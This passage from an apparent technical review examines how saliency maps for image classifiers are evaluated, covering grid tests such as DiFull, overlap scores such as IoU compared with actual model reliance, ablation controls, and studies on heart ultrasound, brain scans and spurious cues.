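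The images are also unusually easy to classify. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele used the 500 or 250 images (depending on the dataset) with the highest scores for their true class, because a map can only be expected to pick out a tile that the network can classify when the tile is shown alone. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, required a confidence of at least 0.99.

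Even in a grid of photographs, the correct tile may not contain all the evidence for its class. In the networks that Rao and colleagues tested, the final layers score the class at every position in the grid and average the results, so every tile can affect the output. In one example, two tiles show dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each photograph correctly by itself, but in the grid the second dog's features influence the score for the first dog's breed.

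Suppose the average score for that breed is 12 in its own tile, 4 in the other dog's tile and 0 in the remaining two. The output is (12 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4, and a quarter of it comes from the other dog's tile. A map that divides the credit in these proportions describes the network correctly but scores only 0.75.

### Disconnecting the tiles

Rao and colleagues' solution, DiFull, changes the network so that the other tiles can't have any influence. It works as follows:

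1. Pass each tile through the convolutional layers separately, so that no feature combines pixels from two tiles.
2. Give each tile its own copy of the classification layers.
3. Compute the saliency map over the whole grid for the output of one tile's copy.

Any score outside that tile is then certainly wrong, because the disconnected tiles can't affect the network's output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), a longer version of the study, contrasts this with blanking out pixels, which can still affect the output through the shape or position of the blank patch.

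The tests used 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs, with 2,000 maps computed per method for each test, on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In the DiFull grids, two opposite corners show the same class. This layout reveals methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it for that output.

In the ordinary grid game, gradient methods applied to the input pixels did poorly, and their positive scores were nearly as likely to be outside the correct tile as inside it. The same methods were almost perfect on DiFull, but that result is less impressive because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, and even random scores would be perfect if they were confined to the correct tile.

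Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern, doing well in the ordinary game but worse on DiFull, where it highlighted both tiles of the repeated class. It gives each feature a single weight for the whole grid, so its map doesn't show which of the two tiles produced the output. RISE did poorly on both tests because its random masks often cover parts of several tiles, and those parts all get the same credit.

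Rao and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from where researchers usually apply it. Grad-CAM explains only the last layers of a network, while gradient methods usually explain all of them. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the final convolutional layer too, it did about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid game. The longer study found similar trends on deeper networks and added LRP, which did well at every layer, but only with carefully chosen settings.

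Blurring the maps also helped. On VGG-11, Integrated Gradients at the input moved ahead of Grad-CAM at the final layer after a blur with a 257-pixel window, wider than a 224-pixel tile. A blur that wide would spread a small object's score far beyond its outline, but the grid game barely penalises this because it tests only which tile the score falls on.

DiFull also tests a network that nobody would use in practice. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the convolutional layers connected across the tiles and separates only the final averaging. It gave very similar results, so the findings don't depend on cutting every connection. But Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neither version can check whether a map highlights the right pixels within the correct tile.

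### Drawing the target

When a computer draws the target, saliency maps can be tested pixel by pixel, as in Kim and colleagues' images of letters and boxes. More recently, Domeniconi and colleagues placed geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, giving each shape a random colour, rotation, size and position. Coarse maps match the smallest shapes poorly. The test images had different backgrounds from the training images, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising backgrounds.

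The chance score still varies with the random sizes, but since a program draws the shapes, a researcher could give them all the same area, or draw each scene several times and change only the size of the shape. The second design would show how a method responds to size alone. Photographs sorted by object size can't show this as cleanly, because large and small objects also differ in class, position and surroundings.

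## What a high overlap score shows about the model

An overlap score compares a saliency map with a ground-truth region without using the model. A program that traces the outlines of birds would score 1 on every bird photograph, with or without a correction for chance, even if nobody ran the classifier that the map is supposed to explain. Correcting for the size of the region therefore helps show whether the map matches the region, but not whether the model uses that region.

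*SVD-Fusion CAM* points out that when a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, a faithful map can get a low overlap score and an unfaithful one a high score. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green landscape a "herd of sheep". A faithful map of the second mistake would highlight the hills.

### Evidence that fills only part of the region

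The evidence a classifier uses often fills only part of a large ground-truth region. *Classification-Specific Parts for Improving Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2019) gives the example of two bird species that differ only in a spot on the head. A classifier needs only the head to tell them apart, so a faithful map covers a small part of the bird's outline and gets a low IoU. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason.

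Networks can often classify a photograph from a small part of it. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searches for the smallest sets of patches that a network can still classify with high confidence. A fifth of the area was enough for 80% of the photographs, while the average ImageNet object fills 35.8% of the image. In 15% of the photographs, the widest search found two such sets with no patch in common.

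A network may use more of the input than it needs. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) counts a set of regions as sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its original score when everything else is blurred. A network that passes this test with only a bird's head may still use the wings when they are visible. The test therefore shows that a partial map can be faithful, but it doesn't establish that a particular partial map is faithful.

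Partial maps are common. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad (2025) applied nine attribution methods to one ImageNet network and compared the maps with outlines of birds, everyday objects and underwater scenes. Some maps highlighted only a bird's beak or belly, or an aeroplane's wings. Score-CAM's average IoU was between 0.52 and 0.65 on the three datasets. On PASCAL photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average, yet its average IoU was 0.70. IoU can't exceed the share of the region that a mask covers, so the two figures must come from different masks or different outlines. Somani and Prasad measured coverage against outlines drawn by a segmentation network, which may explain the mismatch.

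Somani and Prasad are mainly concerned with using saliency maps as training labels for segmentation. For that purpose, a map of the belly alone is incomplete, even if it is faithful to the classifier. They treat the belly map as faithful, but comparing it with an outline can't confirm this, because the attribution method may have missed the rest of the evidence. On PASCAL photographs, the IoU between the Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4, so in those cases at most one of the two maps can mark exactly the pixels that the network used.

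If the model uses every part of the region, it is still right to require the saliency map to cover all of it. Zhou and colleagues require that an explanation not miss important features, and a map that shows only half the evidence fails that requirement.

We can test both positions on a 10 by 10 grid where the ground-truth region is a bird that fills 60 cells, six of which are its head. One classifier uses only the head. Another labels each picture by whether the number of white cells within the bird's outline is odd or even. Changing any one of these 60 cells to or from white changes the correct label, so this classifier must use all of them to be right every time. The selected mask is all the cells that a saliency map highlights.

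| Cells highlighted evenly | IoU with the bird | Mass on the bird | Faithful to the head classifier | Faithful to the odd-or-even classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.10 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Whole bird | 1.00 | 1.00 | No | Yes |

IoU ranks the maps correctly for the odd-or-even classifier and wrongly for the head classifier. Mass doesn't penalise the faithful map of the head, but it also gives a perfect score to a map that omits 54 of the 60 cells that the odd-or-even classifier needs. If the marked region were the head, the two IoUs would swap. So a researcher has to know what the classifier uses before choosing the region, and an outline of the object doesn't show this.

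A model may not need every part of a planted signal. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the beer reviews, where only the articles reveal the label. They trained models that first select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. One model mostly selected the first few words of each review and missed many of the articles, but it was still over 97% accurate. A few articles are enough because all the articles in a review indicate the same label. Zhou and colleagues therefore require a model to select at least one article and prefer that it select as many as possible. They expect high precision from a model that selects few words and high recall from one that selects many.

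### When the absence of a mark is evidence

A model can also use the fact that something is missing, like the network that recognises a class by the lack of a watermark at the top of the image. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by defining the joint effective region. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of elements that planted change $l$ would alter in input $x$, the region is the union over all the changes that could have been made:

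$$G(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x).$$

Zhou and colleagues also ensure that the network uses this region. For a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so no classifier that ignores the planted changes can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, a network that is 95% accurate on new images must be using information inside $G$. Without this step, even a perfect link between a planted cue and the label doesn't guarantee that the network uses the cue. They examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or from the background alone, so neither was certain to be what the network used.

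If the watermark can be in a strip at the top or a strip at the bottom, each covering 30% of the image, using their union as the ground-truth region raises the coverage from 0.30 to 0.60 and a random map's top-L IoU from 0.18 to 0.43. Yet a network can label every image correctly using only the top strip. A map of that strip is then completely faithful, but its IoU with the joint region is only 0.50. Because the joint region includes every place the evidence could be, some of which the network may not use, mass, the measure Zhou and colleagues use, suits this region better than IoU.

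Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues show in *What is Missing?* (2026) that ordinary attribution maps can fail to reveal when a model uses the absence of a feature as evidence. They trained a small network to say whether an image contained a green pixel. For the "no green" output, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which gave that output its positive signal. It couldn't highlight the missing green pixel. On an image with a green pixel, the map for the same output gave that pixel a negative score. If a green pixel can appear anywhere, the joint effective region is the whole image, so every map has a perfect IoU under top-L binarisation.

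Larger networks also use the absence of visual patterns. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before a ResNet-50's classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen because they activated the channel least lowered it to 0.03.

In another experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. Hesse and colleagues penalised attribution on the patches during training, and the share of attribution there fell from 0.40 to 0.08. The network still relied on the absence of a patch to recognise malignancy, although the drop in attribution would suggest that it had largely stopped using the patches. It classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch but only 17% with one.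 When they also penalised the map for the "malignant" output, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 17% to 43%.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes pressure recordings of the gullet in which the sign of disease is a missing contraction. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference image. If the reference is black and the missing contraction also appears black, its attribution is zero where it should be high. Replacing the black reference with a generated healthy version of the same recording raised the share of attribution inside the annotated area from 15% to 28%. The network and the annotation stayed the same, so the lower share was partly due to the attribution method.

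### Two networks that read heart ultrasound

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, by Han and Kim, measures on the same videos both how well the maps agree with the ground-truth region and how much the models use that region. Han and Kim compared a transformer with a convolutional network at estimating the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They used experts' tracings of the ventricle as the ground-truth region. Their overlap score is the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the tracing, and its measured chance level is 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

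To measure how much the network used the ventricle, they replaced the ventricle's pixels with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which preserved the typical brightness but destroyed the structure. As a control, they did the same to an area of equal size outside both the ventricle and the highlighted area. They then compared how much each replacement changed the network's estimate.

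| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional, adults | Convolutional, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap relative to chance on those videos | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

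In adults, the convolutional network's overlap was 18% higher than the transformer's, but it depended on the ventricle three times as much. Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranked the networks correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. But the two ratios needn't be proportional, because with a chance level of 0.164 the overlap ratio can't exceed about 6, while the dependence ratio has no upper limit. Han and Kim also used a different attribution method for each network, so the methods may account for part of the difference in overlap.

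The results for individual videos are stronger evidence because they compare videos within one network. The AUC is the probability that overlap was higher on a video where the network depended heavily on the ventricle than on one where it didn't. For the transformer, the AUC was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. On the 62% of videos where neither replacement mattered, the transformer's overlap was 3.39 times chance, almost the same as its average over all videos.

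The maps may have found real evidence that the experts didn't mark. Han and Kim checked this by replacing the highlighted area outside the ventricle. That area mattered while the ventricle didn't in only 3.3% of videos for the transformer and 4.8% for the convolutional network.

The convolutional network's overlap ratio was higher in children than in adults, but its dependence on the ventricle was lower. The ratio was probably higher in children because it divides overlap by the chance level. Multiplying the ratios by the chance levels gives an overlap of about 0.69 in adults and 0.58 in children. Corrected for chance, these become 0.63 and 0.53, so overlap, like dependence, is higher in adults.

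The result also depends on how the ventricle is replaced. The experts had traced it in only two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced it only in those frames, the transformer's estimate changed no more than it did for the control, because the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames. Their main results come from replacing it in every frame. Repeated random replacements gave consistent measurements, with a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98. Han and Kim acknowledge that a network could get the same information from the muscle around the ventricle, in which case the test would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the ventricle.

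These regions are small, and the overlap ratios already allow for chance, so large ground-truth regions don't explain the gap between overlap and use. Even if every test image had low coverage, a saliency map could score a high overlap with a region the model doesn't use.

### Training a network to match the region

Some researchers train networks to produce saliency maps that match a marked region. If higher overlap went with greater use of the region, this training should also make the networks use the region more.

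Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added a misleading cue that usually matched the class during training, such as a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast. Penalising attribution outside the clothing, or aligning the saliency map with the clothing's outline, raised the attribution mass on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller gain in attribution mass. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on these same test images, so all the accuracy gains are somewhat overstated.

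Training a model on its attribution maps can change its behaviour. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* compares a loss that rewards spreading attribution evenly over an object's box with one that rewards attribution mass anywhere inside it. On the Waterbirds images, accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 43.4% to 51.1% with the even-coverage loss and to 56.1% with the mass loss. On PASCAL, the even-coverage loss gave the best IoU, but the mass loss kept attribution more on the object within the box. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the mass loss but made them markedly worse with the even-coverage loss, because rewarding full coverage of a loose box teaches the network to attribute importance to background.

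A medical study found a similar split between how well maps match the ground truth and whether they show what the model uses. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-scan classifier to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when they cropped or flipped a scan. The pointing-game score against the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's mass on the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Of three tests of whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For pituitary tumours, the classifier was over 94% accurate, although the maps' highest point was on the tumour in less than 13% of cases. It may have used other parts of the scan. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted tumour type in this dataset from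 information outside the tumour, but they don't claim to have shown that their own network did so.

### Replacing the region, and a control that runs out of space

To test directly whether a model uses a region, one has to change the input and observe the prediction. A saliency map can't replace this test because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, not the effect of an intervention.

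The best-known tests of this kind delete elements in order of their map scores and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. Han and Kim object that these tests assume the ranking they are supposed to check, whereas replacing an annotated region doesn't involve the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results depend on how many pixels the researcher replaces at a time, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. Geiger and colleagues built a map with no attribution outside the annotated area, and it did poorly on deletion tests in all three of their medical datasets. They couldn't tell whether the classifiers used evidence outside the area or were reacting to the unnatural replacement pixels.

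Replacing the pixels in a highlighted region can also show whether the model relies on them. In a vision transformer, each patch collects information from the rest of the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) replaces the pixels in the region of a bird photograph that each attribution method ranks as most important. With most methods, the region kept most of its importance because the network had obtained information about the bird from other parts of the image. A saliency map could therefore have a high IoU with a bird's head even if the head's pixels hardly mattered.

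Replacing the region and an equal-sized control is the most useful complement to an overlap score, but it isn't always possible. A control of $L$ elements has to fit into the $N - L$ elements outside the region, which requires

$$L \leq N - L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \leq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the ground-truth region covers more than half the input, a control region of the same size can't fit without overlapping it. Han and Kim's design fails at smaller region sizes because their control must also avoid the highlighted area. If the highlighted area outside the ground-truth region covers 30% of the input, the ground-truth region can cover at most 35%, leaving 35% for the control.

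On a 100-cell grid with a 90-cell region, the largest control outside the region has ten cells. Comparing the effect of replacing the region with the effect of replacing the control mostly measures how much of the image was replaced. Letting the control overlap the region doesn't help, since any 90 cells include at least 80 from the region. A researcher can instead replace ten cells at a time, from either the region or the background. This comparison is fair, but it misses evidence that appears twice in the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing one has no effect, even though the model may use both.

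Another option is to show the model each source of evidence alone. Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on images with only the clothing and on images with only the misleading cue, and used the difference to measure what the network relied on. This needs no control of equal size, because with ten equally common classes, a network that gets nothing from an image is right about 10% of the time. But such images don't look like the training data, and a network that can use a cue alone may not rely on it when other evidence is present.

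If the signal was planted, a researcher can also keep the whole image and move the signal to the other class, as Bhalla and colleagues did with the noise patches on chest X-rays. If the predictions follow the signal, the model uses it. This test needs no unmarked area, so it works even when the signal covers every pixel.
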